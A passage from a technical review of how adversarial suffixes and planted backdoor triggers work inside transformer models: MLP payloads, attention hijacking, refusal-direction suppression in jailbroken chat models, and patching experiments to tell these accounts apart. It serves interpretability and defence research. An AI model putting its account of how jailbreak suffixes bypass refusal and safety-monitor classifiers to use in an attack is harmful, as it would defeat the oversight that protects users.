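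Several suffix tokens can add up in the same way and flip a label that none of them could flip alone. As a hypothetical example, suppose that the review "a real joy.", which has six positions, has a logit difference $D$ of −2 without the payload, so the classifier labels it positive. Suppose also that [CLS] attends equally to every position, and that a payload of 1.0 received with full attention weight would raise $D$ by 7. One suffix token with this payload gets a seventh of the attention and raises $D$ by 1, to −1. Two such tokens get two eighths and raise it by 1.75, to −0.25. Three get three ninths and raise it by 2.33, to +0.33, which changes the label.

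Here each token activates its neurons separately, and their contributions combine only at [CLS]. Attention in the first layer can also mix the three suffix tokens before they reach a neuron. Suppose each token adds 2 to the neuron's input, and the neuron has a bias of −3. With one token, the input is −1 and the activation after GELU is −0.16. With two tokens the activation is 0.84, and with three it is 3.00. The neuron detects the combination because it is almost inactive for any single token but strongly active for all three.

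Replacing or dropping suffix tokens would distinguish these two kinds of payload. If the tokens act separately, their neurons should stay active when the other suffix tokens are replaced with filler, and dropping one token should weaken the attack moderately. If a neuron detects the combination, dropping one token would cut its activation from 3.00 to 0.84, a loss of 72%. An MLP can't mix positions, so a payload that depends on combinations needs attention among the suffix positions first, even if it becomes visible in an MLP neuron.

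### Why early layers are plausible

The architecture partly explains where the signal forms. In BERT-base, MLP neurons at the suffix positions in layer 12 cannot affect [CLS], because no attention block follows to carry their output there. Neurons in layer 11 have one attention block after them, and neurons in layer 2 have ten. Output from early neurons can also change the vectors at other words, which later layers then process further.

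A patch to an early MLP affects every later layer, which makes patching results harder to interpret. The MLP might score high because it builds the payload, or because it does general preparatory work that later layers need to function properly.

In the early layers, each position also still mostly represents its own token. *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) tracks individual words through a BERT model fine-tuned on IMDb film reviews. In the paper's example, the vocabulary embedding closest to the vector at "ashamed" was that of "ashamed" itself through layer 9. After layer 10 the closest was [SEP], and by layer 12 the nearest neighbours included "2005" and "courses". The paper also cites earlier work reporting that BERT's lower layers encode token positions well, while higher layers encode more hierarchical structure.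 A gibberish suffix has little hierarchical structure, so it plausibly works through individual tokens and their immediate neighbours. That is a reason to look in the early layers, though it doesn't show that the signal forms there.

The layer where a suffix changes the activations most is probably not where the adversarial signal forms, because even very mild edits tend to cause larger changes in deeper layers. In each of 500 reviews, Conti and colleagues replaced single tokens with their nearest neighbours in the vocabulary and kept the five replacements that shifted the embeddings least, mostly changes to punctuation marks and numbers. They then measured the distance between the original and altered hidden states after every layer. The mean distance grew with depth in every layer except the last, and it varied more between reviews in the deeper layers. The researchers attribute the drop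 in the last layer to fine-tuning, which makes that layer behave more like a classifier than like the general encoder below it.

An adversarial suffix would very likely produce its largest activation differences late in the network, even if the decisive computation happened in layer 2. Differences also grow across BERT's layers after ordinary edits to the input, so this growth is not evidence of an attack. A fair comparison would measure how far the activations for two harmless suffixes diverge across the layers, then test whether the activations for an adversarial suffix diverge from both faster or in a more consistent direction.

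The harmless suffixes should also have tokens as rare as those in the adversarial one. In a separate test, Conti and colleagues found that replacing rare words shifted the embeddings more than replacing common ones.

### What would count against an MLP payload

Alternatively, the signal may already be complete in the embeddings, which would point in a direction that attention can pass on and the classifier can use. This is a stronger claim than that the suffix's tokens and their positions determine everything the network computes from them, which is trivially true. In a sentiment classifier, the embedding of "awful" might point in such a direction without any processing by an MLP. The residual stream carries the embeddings forward, so later layers could use them directly.

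Patching can distinguish between the two accounts. One experiment keeps the adversarial tokens but restores the early MLP outputs at the suffix positions to their control values. If the label still flips, the embeddings are enough without the adversarial MLP outputs. The reverse experiment inserts only the adversarial MLP outputs into a run with a harmless suffix. If this flips the label, the adversarial embeddings aren't necessary.

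Alternatively, attention may assemble the signal, and the MLPs may only amplify it or pass it on. One could test this by restoring the attention outputs at the suffix positions and checking whether the payload neurons stop activating. Blocking only the attention between suffix tokens would be a more specific test, since the suffix positions also receive information from the review. The abstract of the ICML paper doesn't settle the question, because its result is compatible both with neurons that respond to single tokens and with neurons that respond to combinations of tokens that attention has assembled.

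Studies of backdoored decoders offer evidence for both the MLP and the attention account.

### A backdoor in the MLPs of GPT-2

In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) concluded that early-layer MLPs, together with the initial embeddings, matter most for a backdoor. They began with toy versions of the decoder GPT-2, with three layers and 338,000 weights. The vocabulary contained only positive and negative words, plus neutral words in a second version. Ordinary training sequences kept to one sentiment, but in 3% of the sequences, negative words followed a particular positive word, the trigger.

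To measure the backdoor, the researchers counted how many of the ten words with the highest logits were negative. They then removed one module at a time by mean ablation, which replaces a module's output with its average over inputs without the trigger. In the three-sentiment model before ablation, 23% of these words were negative after a positive word and the trigger. Ablating any layer's MLP reduced this share to zero. Ablating layer 2's attention raised it to 63%, and ablating layer 3's attention raised it to 50%. Ablating layer 1's attention also reduced it to zero, but the model then no longer produced coherent sequences.

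In the two-sentiment model, every MLP was again essential, but ablating layer 3's attention also cut the share from 35% to 8%.

Mean ablation identified the first three MLPs as necessary for the negative output, but only the first and third pushed towards negative words, so a module can be essential without producing the adversarial signal itself. The logit lens translates a module's output into words by multiplying it by the matrix that the model normally applies at the end. At the trigger position, the first MLP's top ten words were all negative, and the third's were 75% negative. The second MLP's were all positive, although ablating it eliminated the negative output just as thoroughly.

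The researchers call their activation patching result inconclusive. When they replaced module outputs in the trigger run with outputs from a run on two positive words, the model lost almost all of its negative output, and they suspect that the inserted activations disrupted it too much. Their evidence for the MLPs therefore comes mainly from mean ablation, the logit lens and a training experiment in which they froze parts of the network while it learned the backdoor. With every MLP frozen, the model learned a weak backdoor that produced 60% less negative output and took 50% longer to train. The model learned the best backdoors when the MLPs were trainable, especially when only the embeddings and the first MLP were.

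The larger experiment used GPT-2 Medium, with 24 layers and 355 million weights. Lamparth and Reuel inserted a three-word phrase near the start of 3% of the training paragraphs and replaced a later sentence with a toxic one. A separate classifier then rated the model's output. Its average toxicity probability was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. Mean ablation of single modules changed the first figure as follows:

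| Layer | Attention ablated | MLP ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Removing modules from layer 1 had the largest effects, but these are weak evidence about the backdoor because removing either module made the model's language incoherent. In layers 2, 3, 4 and 6, removing the MLP weakened the backdoor far more than removing the attention. Removing modules after layer 8 made no significant difference. Removing the MLPs of layers 2 and 3 together reduced toxicity to 0.12, only slightly lower than removing layer 3's MLP alone. Their contributions are therefore not additive. Removing one module eliminates more than half of the toxicity the trigger adds, but about a third remains after removing two.

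The researchers then tried to rebuild the backdoor. They replaced the ablated MLPs with a simple linear map:

$$f(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,(a_i\cdot h)\,a_i$$

The map keeps only the few directions $a_i$ along which the module's outputs vary most. It measures how much of each direction the hidden state $h$ contains and returns that direction scaled by $\sigma_i$. With two directions in each of the two layers, toxicity rose from 0.12 to 0.19, but it fell to 0.07 with other scaling factors. In the toy models, one or two directions reproduced the negative share almost exactly, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers had tuned the scaling factors to match that share.

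The embeddings also contributed. When the researchers put such maps into a GPT-2 Medium without a backdoor, toxicity on the trigger rose from 0.00 to only 0.03. It reached 0.06 when they also replaced 40% of the numbers in the trigger tokens' embeddings with numbers from a swear word's embedding. An MLP's input comes from the embedding and the attention before it, and in a backdoored model, training can adjust all three at once.

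The result has limited implications for adversarial suffixes, because poisoned training can change the weights, while a GCG suffix has to use them as they are. Freezing a single MLP during the poisoned training lowered toxicity to between 0.12 and 0.14, whether the MLP was in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22. So where a backdoor ends up depends partly on which weights training is allowed to change. Lamparth and Reuel write that their findings don't apply to adversarial inputs, which in their view usually exploit responses that the model never learned on natural language.

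### A backdoor that attention assembles

Kulumba and colleagues found that processing is divided differently across the layers of Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer decoder (numbered 0 to 31). Its developers had planted the nine-token Latin trigger for French output during pre-training. The researchers replaced the trigger's embeddings with random noise, then restored the intact activations one place at a time and measured how much of the preference for French returned. They describe three phases.

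In the first phase, attention combines the trigger tokens. Restoring the residual vectors at all nine trigger positions recovered about 100% of the effect from the first layer onward, so the embeddings contain all the necessary information. Restoring only the last position recovered little in the earliest layers and more in later ones, with the steepest rise around layers 4 and 5. The researchers conclude that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the trigger at its last token.

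Many heads contribute to this step. The strongest contributed 2% to 3% of the effect, and the top ten together 20% to 25%. When the researchers shuffled the nine tokens, the contributions of all 128 heads they tested in layers 3 to 6 were close to zero. Shuffling whole words did much less damage, though reversing the three words cut the success rate from 98.9% to 69.8%. The researchers suggest that heads first combine the pieces of each word, which depends on their order, and then add up the three words, whose order matters little.

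In the second phase, from layer 8 to layer 30, the signal stays at the last position in a form unlike ordinary French. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell French from English text by the residual vector at each layer. The probes identified ordinary French in every layer but classified the triggered text as English through most of the middle and late layers. Yet corrupting the last position in any of those layers removed the French output. The researchers infer that the signal is at right angles to the model's normal distinction between French and English. This inference is shaky because that distinction had no consistent direction in layers 16 to 29, but the corruption result doesn't depend on it. No MLP in the middle layers contributed to the signal. The attention of layer 17 recovered 22% on average, with large differences between prompts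 and no clear explanation.

The third phase takes place in the last layer, where the MLP turns the hidden signal into a preference for French words. Restoring this one module's output recovered 62% of the effect. MLPs therefore matter in this model, but their largest contribution comes after attention has assembled the signal.

The timing of the first phase depends on what replaces the trigger. Restoring the last position at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect when the replacement was random noise and 47% when it was the embeddings of common English words. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points. The researchers attribute the gap at layer 3 to the noise, which they say leaves the attention heads in the next few layers without usable input at the other trigger positions. They found the steepest rise around layers 4 and 5 with both methods. But the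 choice of control makes the biggest difference in the early layers, so it could affect whether a signal in BERT appears to form in layer 1 or layer 4.

### Why the two decoder studies differ

Triggers differ in whether the network must combine several tokens to detect them. In the toy models of Lamparth and Reuel, the trigger is a single word, so an MLP can respond to its embedding directly. No single token identifies the nine-token Latin trigger, and its effect depends on the order of tokens within each word, so some form of attention has to combine them first. A GCG suffix could be of either kind. If shuffling its tokens barely weakens it, that would suggest that each token contributes separately and the effects add up. If shuffling destroys its effect, attention or position information must play a part.

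The two studies also took measurements in different places. Kulumba and colleagues measured the effect of each MLP only at the last trigger position, so they would have missed an early MLP that prepared the signal at one of the other eight positions, where a payload in the ICML paper's sense might be. In their decoder, collecting the trigger at its last token both assembles the signal and delivers it to the readout, whereas in BERT these are separate steps. The apparent "composition by attention" in the decoder may therefore correspond partly to the second stage of the BERT circuit.

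There is more agreement on depth. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), which also examined Gaperon models, used layer-by-layer activation patching and found that trigger information forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the network, across output languages and model sizes. In BERT-base, that range would end at layer 3. The paper tested planted triggers in decoders, so the range is only a starting point for studying adversarial suffixes in BERT-style classifiers.

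Two older studies examined backdoored encoders, but they looked only at attention weights, which show where a position could receive information from, not whether that information affects the output. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021) examined a trigger that the tokeniser splits into "u" and "##w". In the first three layers of the backdoored model, "u" attended to "##w", while [CLS] attended little to "##w" in most layers. This would be expected if the trigger's pieces combine locally before anything reaches the readout, and it suggests that an encoder can also use early attention to combine pieces.

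*Apple of Sodom* (2022) inserted a single-token trigger, "cf", into "I love the music". The backdoored model's [CLS] token attended strongly to the trigger, but only in the last four layers, while the clean model's never attended to it. If attention weights are any guide, a signal can form early at the trigger and stay there for much of the network before [CLS] picks it up directly.

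## How does the signal reach the other token positions?

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* reports that the payload reaches the non-suffix positions through the attention keys at the suffix positions. This is the second stage of the circuit the researchers found in their four BERT-family classifiers.

The role of the keys is the informative part of this finding, since only attention moves information between positions. A token's key affects how much attention the token gets, but not what information it passes on. If the keys matter, a suffix works at least partly by changing how much attention it gets.

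The numbers in a key never enter another position's vector. When a stronger key changes the vector at [CLS], [CLS] receives more of the suffix's values and less of the review's. The abstract doesn't separate these two effects or identify the attention heads involved. It also doesn't specify whether the signal goes straight to [CLS] or passes through the words of the review first.

### From payload to key

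The two stages connect because each layer computes its keys from the residual stream. Suppose an early MLP adds a vector $\Delta x_j$ to the residual stream at suffix position $j$. Ignoring layer normalisation, the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ in a later head changes by

$$\Delta s_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot(\Delta x_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where $q_i$ is the query at position $i$ and $W_K$ is the matrix that turns residual vectors into keys. In BERT-base, $\sqrt{d_k}$ is 8, so raising the score by 3 takes an increase of 24 in the dot product. Three neurons could do this if each had an activation of 2 and an output vector that, once multiplied by $W_K$, had a dot product of 4 with the query.

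The head computes the suffix token's key and value from the same residual vector. The MLP's output can therefore both draw attention to the suffix token and supply the content that the other positions receive. Patching the MLP changes the key and the value together, so finding out which one the label depends on requires patching the later keys and values separately.

A universal suffix needs keys that match the queries of many different reviews. This is easy at [CLS] in the first layer, where the query is the same for every review because [CLS] always starts with the same vector. An MLP payload can't use this fixed query because it can affect keys only from the second layer on, where the query at [CLS] already depends partly on the review.

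### Weight and content

Take a single attention head that updates [CLS] from five tokens, four from the review and one from the suffix. If all five have equal scores, the suffix token gets 0.2 of the attention. Raising its score by 3 gives it

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3+4}\approx0.83$$

Now reduce each value to one number that measures how far it pushes towards the wrong label. The four review tokens have values of −1. The suffix token has a value of 0 in the control run and +1 in the attack run. Combining the keys and values of the two runs gives four possible outputs:

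| Suffix key from | Suffix value from | Weight on the suffix | Output of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control run | Control run | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| Control run | Attack run | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Attack run | Control run | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| Attack run | Attack run | 0.83 | +0.67 |

With a suffix value of +1, the stronger key moves the output from −0.60 to +0.67. With a suffix value of 0, the suffix adds nothing to the output directly, but the stronger key still moves it from −0.80 to −0.17 by taking attention away from the review.

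In general, if the suffix token's weight rises by $\Delta\alpha$, the output changes by

$$\Delta o=\Delta\alpha\,(v_s-v_c)$$

where $v_s$ is the suffix token's value and $v_c$ is the average value of the review tokens, weighted by the attention they get. If the suffix token also had a value of −1, no amount of extra attention would change the output.

He and colleagues split the change in a head's output in a similar way, in a proof about their decoder classifiers:

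$$\hat o-o=\sum_j\alpha_j(\hat v_j-v_j)+\sum_j(\hat\alpha_j-\alpha_j)\,\hat v_j$$

Symbols with a hat refer to the perturbed run, and symbols without one refer to the clean run. The first term is the value route, and the second is the route through queries and keys. In the example, the first accounts for 0.20 of the total change of 1.47, and the second accounts for 1.27, or 86%.

That percentage depends on a choice in the formula. The first term uses the old weights and the second uses the new values, so the second includes any effect that occurs only when both weights and values change. Using the new weights and the old values instead gives 0.83 for the value route and 0.63 for the key route, which makes the key route's share 43%. Both splits are arithmetically correct. A study could therefore report that the signal travels "through the keys" when the values matter about as much. Researchers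 can check for this by patching both keys and values, by restoring as well as by inserting.

He et al. show that repairing only the last token can still let adversarial information from the earlier suffix tokens reach it, so their defence covers a whole window of positions. Their proof gives a lower bound on this leak, but the bound subtracts the query and key term, because changed attention weights might cancel out the changed values. It therefore guarantees a leak only when the value term is larger, and offers little guidance about a suffix that relies on its keys.

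### New content or missing content

A suffix that delivers a payload and a suffix that drowns out the review can produce the same attention map. Patching can tell them apart:

- Keep the attack's keys and restore the suffix's values to those of the control run. If the label stays wrong, the suffix didn't need to deliver anything beyond what a harmless suffix would.
- Keep the suffix's contribution from the attack run and restore the review's contribution to its control size. If the label stays wrong, delivery is enough without crowding out. In the example the output would be −0.80 + 0.83 = +0.03.
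- Remove the suffix and raise the attention to a token such as [SEP] by the same amount. If the label changes just as often, the suffix's own content is probably irrelevant.

The second patch is the least natural because its attention weights add up to more than one, which a softmax never produces. Its result would need support from one of the other patches.

Crowding out can also be tested without patching. If a suffix crowds out most of the review, the classifier should fall back on the label it gives when it has little evidence. If that label is "positive", crowding out could turn negative reviews positive but would be unlikely to turn positive reviews negative. A suffix might still turn a mixed review negative by taking over only the heads that respond to praise, leaving the criticism to determine the label, but this would not work on a review that contains only praise. Equal success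 in both directions on one-sided reviews would therefore favour delivery.

The suffix gets a smaller share of the attention in a longer review. With 200 review tokens and ten suffix tokens at equal scores, it gets less than 5%, so its values would have to be very large to change the output. Raising the ten scores by 3 gives the suffix 50%, and raising them by about 4.6 gives it the same 83% as in the short example. Because the softmax is exponential, a modest increase in score makes up for a large increase in length. An attack on long reviews therefore benefits from suffix keys that raise these scores, whatever information the suffix's values carry.

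### Attention drift in backdoored BERT models

Between 2021 and 2024, several studies of backdoored BERT models found that triggers attract attention. These results are now mostly of historical interest for adversarial suffixes, which work without poisoned training, but they show that an encoder can route a signal this way.

*Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* examines attention in the sentence "I love the movie" with the trigger "uw" inserted. In the backdoored model, [CLS] attends strongly to the trigger's first piece, "u", in layers 7 to 12. In the clean model, it gives both pieces very little weight. The paper combines all the heads of a layer into one map, so a single specialised head would be hard to see.

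Inserting "u" alone, even repeatedly, never produced the backdoor's output. [CLS] attended to "u" only when the second piece, "##w", came with it. This suggests that the attention from "u" to "##w" in the first three layers changes the key at "u", which then attracts attention from [CLS] in the second half of the network. As in the ICML account, the trigger positions change first and other positions attend to them afterwards, but here attention rather than an MLP appears to make the first change.

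Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, studied more than single sentences and tested whether the attention matters. They looked for heads in which most tokens give their largest attention weight to the same token. In one example, that token was "brilliant" until the researchers inserted the trigger "entirely", which then took its place. They call this shift attention focus drifting.

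On IMDB film reviews, 79% of the backdoored models had at least one head whose attention drifted from a sentiment word to the trigger, compared with 10% of the clean models. For heads that normally focus on a separator ([CLS], [SEP], a comma or a full stop), the figures were 86% and 1%. Most of the drifting heads were in the last three of the 12 layers.

The researchers then removed the drifting heads and measured how much accuracy on reviews with the trigger improved. These are the averages for the backdoored IMDB models, which had 96 heads each:

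| Normal focus of the head | Heads with this focus | Heads that drifted | Accuracy gained by removing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment word | 7.0 | 4.9 | 2.2 points |
| Separator | 47.3 | 13.9 | 22.3 points |
| Any other token | 10.1 | 7.0 | 6.0 points |

Lyu and colleagues were surprised that the separator heads mattered most in a sentiment task, and suggest this is because there are so many of them. But if the gains are roughly additive, their number can't be the whole reason, because removing a drifting separator head gained about 1.6 points, while removing a drifting sentiment head gained only 0.4.

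Removing all the drifting heads together raised accuracy by 31 points on IMDB and by 22 to 32 points across four datasets. The IMDB trigger worked on about 97% of reviews, so accuracy on triggered reviews would have risen from about 3% to about 34%, leaving about two thirds of the labels wrong. These results support a weaker claim than the one Lyu and colleagues set out to confirm, which was that drifting is the main cause of the wrong labels.

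Some of the improvement may also come from damage to the model. Random guessing between two labels would score about 50%, more than the pruned models did, so anything that pushes a network towards guessing would look like a partial recovery. The pruning was unusually severe because it removed each head's share of the residual connection as well as its attention.

Pruning also affects the two kinds of attack differently. Removing a head stops it from passing on the trigger's content, but doesn't restore the review content it would normally have passed on. A trigger that works only by crowding out the review in those heads might therefore still work after all of them are removed. The remaining errors could come from the missing review content, from routes outside the drifting heads, or from both.

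*Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (Wang, 2024), a course-project report, compares 95 backdoored and 94 clean models trained on IMDB. It reports a "trigger head", where most tokens attend most strongly to the trigger, in 93.68% of the backdoored models and 0% of the clean ones. It also gives the count of backdoored models as 90 out of 95, which is 94.74%, so one of the two figures is wrong (89 out of 95 gives 93.68%). The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

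Of the 88 clean models with heads focused on sentiment words, 45 had at least one such head that shifted towards an inserted trigger word. The shift occurred in 31% of sentences, compared with 91% in the backdoored models, and the trigger got an average attention weight of 0.21, compared with 0.69. An ordinary model can thus give an inserted word a good deal of attention without being trained to. A claim that a GCG suffix hijacks attention in BERT therefore needs a harmless suffix of equally odd tokens for comparison.

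### Hijacked attention in chat models

Most of the evidence about attention in adversarial suffix attacks comes from decoders that generate text. GCG suffixes, for example, make a chat model answer requests that it would otherwise refuse. The model's chat template places a few fixed tokens between the user's text and the answer. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied how GCG suffixes affect these template tokens.

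The researchers blocked attention from the template tokens to the suffix and, in another experiment, patched the attention outputs. They conclude that the attack depends on information flowing from the suffix to the template tokens. This is partly unsurprising because the causal mask lets the suffix affect only the template and the answer, but the experiments narrow this down to the template.

Ben-Tov and colleagues compared suffixes using a dominance score, which measures how much of the attention update at the template tokens comes from the suffix. GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as other kinds of suffix. Suffixes that worked on more requests also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.55 at layer 20. That correlation leaves most of the variation between suffixes unexplained, but suppressing the mechanism made the attacks less successful, so the mechanism is not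 just a by-product of a good suffix.

A score based on updates is more informative than attention weights alone, because it accounts for the values. In the five-token example, a suffix token with 0.83 of the attention and a value of 0 adds nothing to the update, yet it would look like the most important token on an attention map.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks* (2026) links adversarial suffixes to attention sinks, which also occur when transformers process ordinary text. An attention sink is a token that receives disproportionately high attention from the tokens after it, typically the marker at the start of a text, a punctuation mark or a chat model's template token. The paper reports that tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks too. Weakening the influence of these sinks reduced attack success by up to 84%, and strengthening it increased success by up to 276%.

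Both figures are relative changes and the largest that the researchers observed. An 84% reduction would take a success rate from 50% to 8%. A 276% increase would take it from 20% to 75%, and is possible only when the attack starts out fairly weak. Success rates changed in both directions, which is better evidence of a causal role than the size of either maximum.

The same paper traces the effect to the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream that chat models use when they decline a request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already linked this direction to suffixes in Qwen 1.8B Chat, a small decoder. The team ran 128 harmful requests in three versions: unchanged, with one adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The adversarial suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction to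 a level close to that of harmless requests.

The random suffixes show that not just any added text has this effect. But the result fits both delivery and crowding out. The suffix may add a vector that opposes refusal, or it may keep later positions from receiving the parts of the request that would have caused refusal. The attention-sink paper gives some support to delivery, because it reports that the sink tokens cause changes along the refusal direction that accumulate across layers. Review classifiers have no refusal direction, but the direction that separates "positive" from "negative" at [CLS] could play the same role, and researchers could measure it with the same three versions of the input.

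### Is hijacking a rival explanation?

The ICML paper contrasts its sparse set of MLP neurons with earlier work that centred on attention hijacking. Both accounts can easily be true, because they describe different steps. Keys that draw an unusual share of attention to the suffix are a form of hijacking, and a payload written by early MLPs could make those keys so strong. Ben-Tov and colleagues did not explore the role of the MLPs or the direction of what the suffix adds, so their results don't rule out a payload.

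The overlap isn't guaranteed, however, because a strong payload needs little extra attention. If the suffix token in the five-token example had a value of +4, a weight of 0.3 would be enough for an output of +0.5. The key would still matter, since a weight of 0.2 would give an output of 0, but a weight of 0.3 wouldn't look like hijacking on an attention map. Whether BERT's suffixes hijack attention in the stronger sense depends on how much the weight changes, and the abstract gives no figure for that.

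Hijacking would be a true rival if it happened without the MLPs. A rare token's embedding might produce a strong key in some head by itself, and the head might then drown out the review. To test this, a researcher could restore the early MLP outputs at the suffix positions to their control values and use path patching to limit where the restored outputs go. There are three informative results:

- The attack fails when the restored outputs affect only the later keys. The payload then matters because it attracts attention.
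- The attack fails when they affect only the later values. The payload is then part of what the other positions receive.
- The attack survives when they affect both. The early MLPs aren't needed for this route, and hijacking explains the changed label without them.

The first two results can occur together, as they would in the five-token example, where restoring either the key or the value makes the output negative again. The evidence so far suggests that hijacking is more a description of the second stage than an alternative to the first. But the evidence for an MLP payload comes from encoder classifiers and the evidence for hijacking comes from chat models, so it is still unclear whether suffix keys draw attention as strongly in BERT as in chat models.

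### What changes when the trigger moves

If GCG attacks depended on receiving a large share of late-layer attention, attacks that succeed from other positions should receive a large share too. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, tested this in five chat models by running the search for strings placed before the request as well as after it. Prefixes succeeded more often than suffixes in Qwen2.5-7B (60% of requests versus 45%) but less often in Mistral-7B (71% versus 94%).

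Eddoubi and colleagues then measured how strongly the answer's tokens attended to the adversarial string and to the original request. With successful suffixes, the later layers attended more to the string, as the hijacking account predicts. With successful prefixes, only the earlier layers did, and most layers attended more to the request. The researchers show the pattern in detail for Llama-2-7B and report the same trend in the other models.

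Strong late attention to the trigger is therefore not necessary for a GCG attack to succeed. This doesn't refute the causal results for suffixes, because in a decoder a prefix can act through the words of the request, while a suffix cannot. Those words come after the prefix and can attend to it, so their vectors may contain its signal. Late attention to the request would then pass that signal to the answer tokens. Eddoubi and colleagues measured attention only from the answer tokens, so they would have missed the request's attention to the prefix.

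A suffix can take the same indirect route in an encoder, because "joy" can attend to tokens on either side. A map of the attention from [CLS] to the suffix could look normal even if the suffix had changed the representation of every word in the review a few layers earlier. Anyone looking for hijacking in BERT should therefore measure attention to the suffix from all non-suffix positions, starting in the early layers.

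He and colleagues found a much clearer effect of position in a classifier. They ran GCG on film reviews with the decoder Pythia-1.4B, using ten added tokens in each case:

| Position of the added tokens | Attack success without a defence |
|---|---|
| After the review | 97% |
| 90% of the way through | 58% |
| Before the review | 26% |

They attribute the order to the readout at the last token, which a string placed earlier can influence only through attention. The large drop between the first two rows fits this explanation. A suffix occupies the readout position, so its own embedding and MLP outputs feed directly into the label. A string placed just before the final tenth of the review loses that advantage, even though it is still fairly close to the end.

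In a decoder, a prefix can affect every word of the review and a suffix can affect none of them, yet the prefix did worst. So the number of positions a string can influence doesn't determine how well it works here. The search ran for only ten rounds, and a longer one might narrow the gap.

There is no obvious reason for an encoder that reads out at [CLS] to show the same order. [CLS] is at the start, so neither a suffix token nor a prefix token placed after [CLS] occupies the readout position. Without a causal mask, [CLS] can attend directly to every position in every layer. The suffix therefore loses both advantages it has in a decoder, being at the readout and being the last thing before it.

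Position could still matter in BERT for other reasons. The starting vectors depend on position, so the same token has a different key at the front than at the end. Some heads may attend more to nearby tokens, which would favour a prefix because it is next to [CLS]. But a suffix is next to [SEP], and about half the heads in the models of Lyu and colleagues focused on separators. Wang put the triggers at the beginning of the sentence and writes that they redirect attention similarly from any other position, but gives no figures. Those models had also learned their triggers during training.

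The experiment by He and colleagues would be easy to repeat on a fine-tuned BERT. It would need harmless strings in the same three places as controls, because a prefix shifts every word of the review, and that shift alone might cause some of an adversarial prefix's effect. If attacks then succeeded about equally often in all three places, the readout would probably explain the large differences between positions in Pythia. If suffixes still did best, the cause would have to be something particular to the end of the text, such as the neighbouring [SEP].

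## Can the neurons that carry the signal be interpreted?

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors* reports that independently optimised GCG attacks converge on a sparse, interpretable set of MLP neurons. If that is right, a few of the 36,864 MLP neurons in a network like BERT-base could explain why many different gibberish strings work. But "independent", "sparse" and "interpretable" could each be meant in a weak or a strong sense, and it isn't clear from the abstract which applies.

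### Independent attacks

Two searches can differ in their random seed, their starting filler, the texts they attack or the label they aim for. Changing only the seed makes them only weakly independent. If both start from "the the the" on the same batch of reviews, they compute the same gradient at the first step and so get the same shortlist of replacement tokens, differing only in which swaps they randomly draw. They may well end up with some of the same tokens, and shared neurons would then be unsurprising, because the input to an early MLP neuron depends largely on the token at its position.

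Convergence on the same neurons would be more informative if the strings shared no tokens and came from different reviews, because the searches would then have found different ways to activate those neurons.

A separate test is to change the target label. If a neuron helps attacks towards both "negative" and "positive", it is unlikely to work by pushing directly towards one label. It could instead be strengthening the suffix's attention keys, so that the model attends more to the suffix whichever label the suffix promotes.

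### How much overlap to expect

Suppose a researcher ranks the 3,072 neurons in one BERT-base layer by their effect on the logit difference and keeps the top 20 for each attack. Two random lists of this length would share, on average,

$$\frac{20\times20}{3072}\approx0.13$$

neurons, because each neuron on one list has a 20 in 3,072 chance of being on the other. They would share at least one neuron about 12% of the time and at least two about 0.7% of the time. But ten attacks make 45 pairs, and the chance that at least one pair shares two neurons by luck is more than a quarter. The average over all pairs is therefore more informative than the best pair.

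This baseline is easy to exceed, because some neurons may respond strongly to almost any odd string. If 60 neurons in the layer do so, and every list is a random 20 of those 60, two lists share 6.7 neurons on average. That is about 50 times the chance figure, but the overlap shows only that both strings are odd. Ranking neurons by attribution patching doesn't solve the problem, because a neuron with a large gradient can rank high regardless of why its activation changed.

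Random suffixes provide a stricter control. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* used them as a comparison in Qwen 1.8B Chat. A researcher could generate many random suffixes from tokens as rare as those in the attacks, then list the top 20 neurons for each suffix. If two attacks share seven neurons on average, and an attack and a random suffix share six, the overlap between attacks is mostly a response to odd text. If an attack and a random suffix share only one, the neurons that attacks share are fairly specific to attacks.

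Optimised strings that failed to change the label would be an even closer control, since they come from the same search.

### How few neurons are enough

Sparsity can mean that few neurons are active or that few neurons cause most of the effect. Explaining an attack requires the second kind. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) measures it with two scores. Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that remains when everything outside a chosen set of neurons is fixed at its average activation. Completeness is the share that remains when the chosen set is fixed at its average activation instead. A perfect set scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness, so lower completeness is better.

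For a suffix, control-run activations can replace the averages. Let $D(S)$ be the logit difference when the neurons in $S$ keep their attack values and all other MLP neurons at the suffix positions take their control values. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{D(S)-D(\varnothing)}{D(\text{all})-D(\varnothing)},\qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{D(S^{c})-D(\varnothing)}{D(\text{all})-D(\varnothing)}$$

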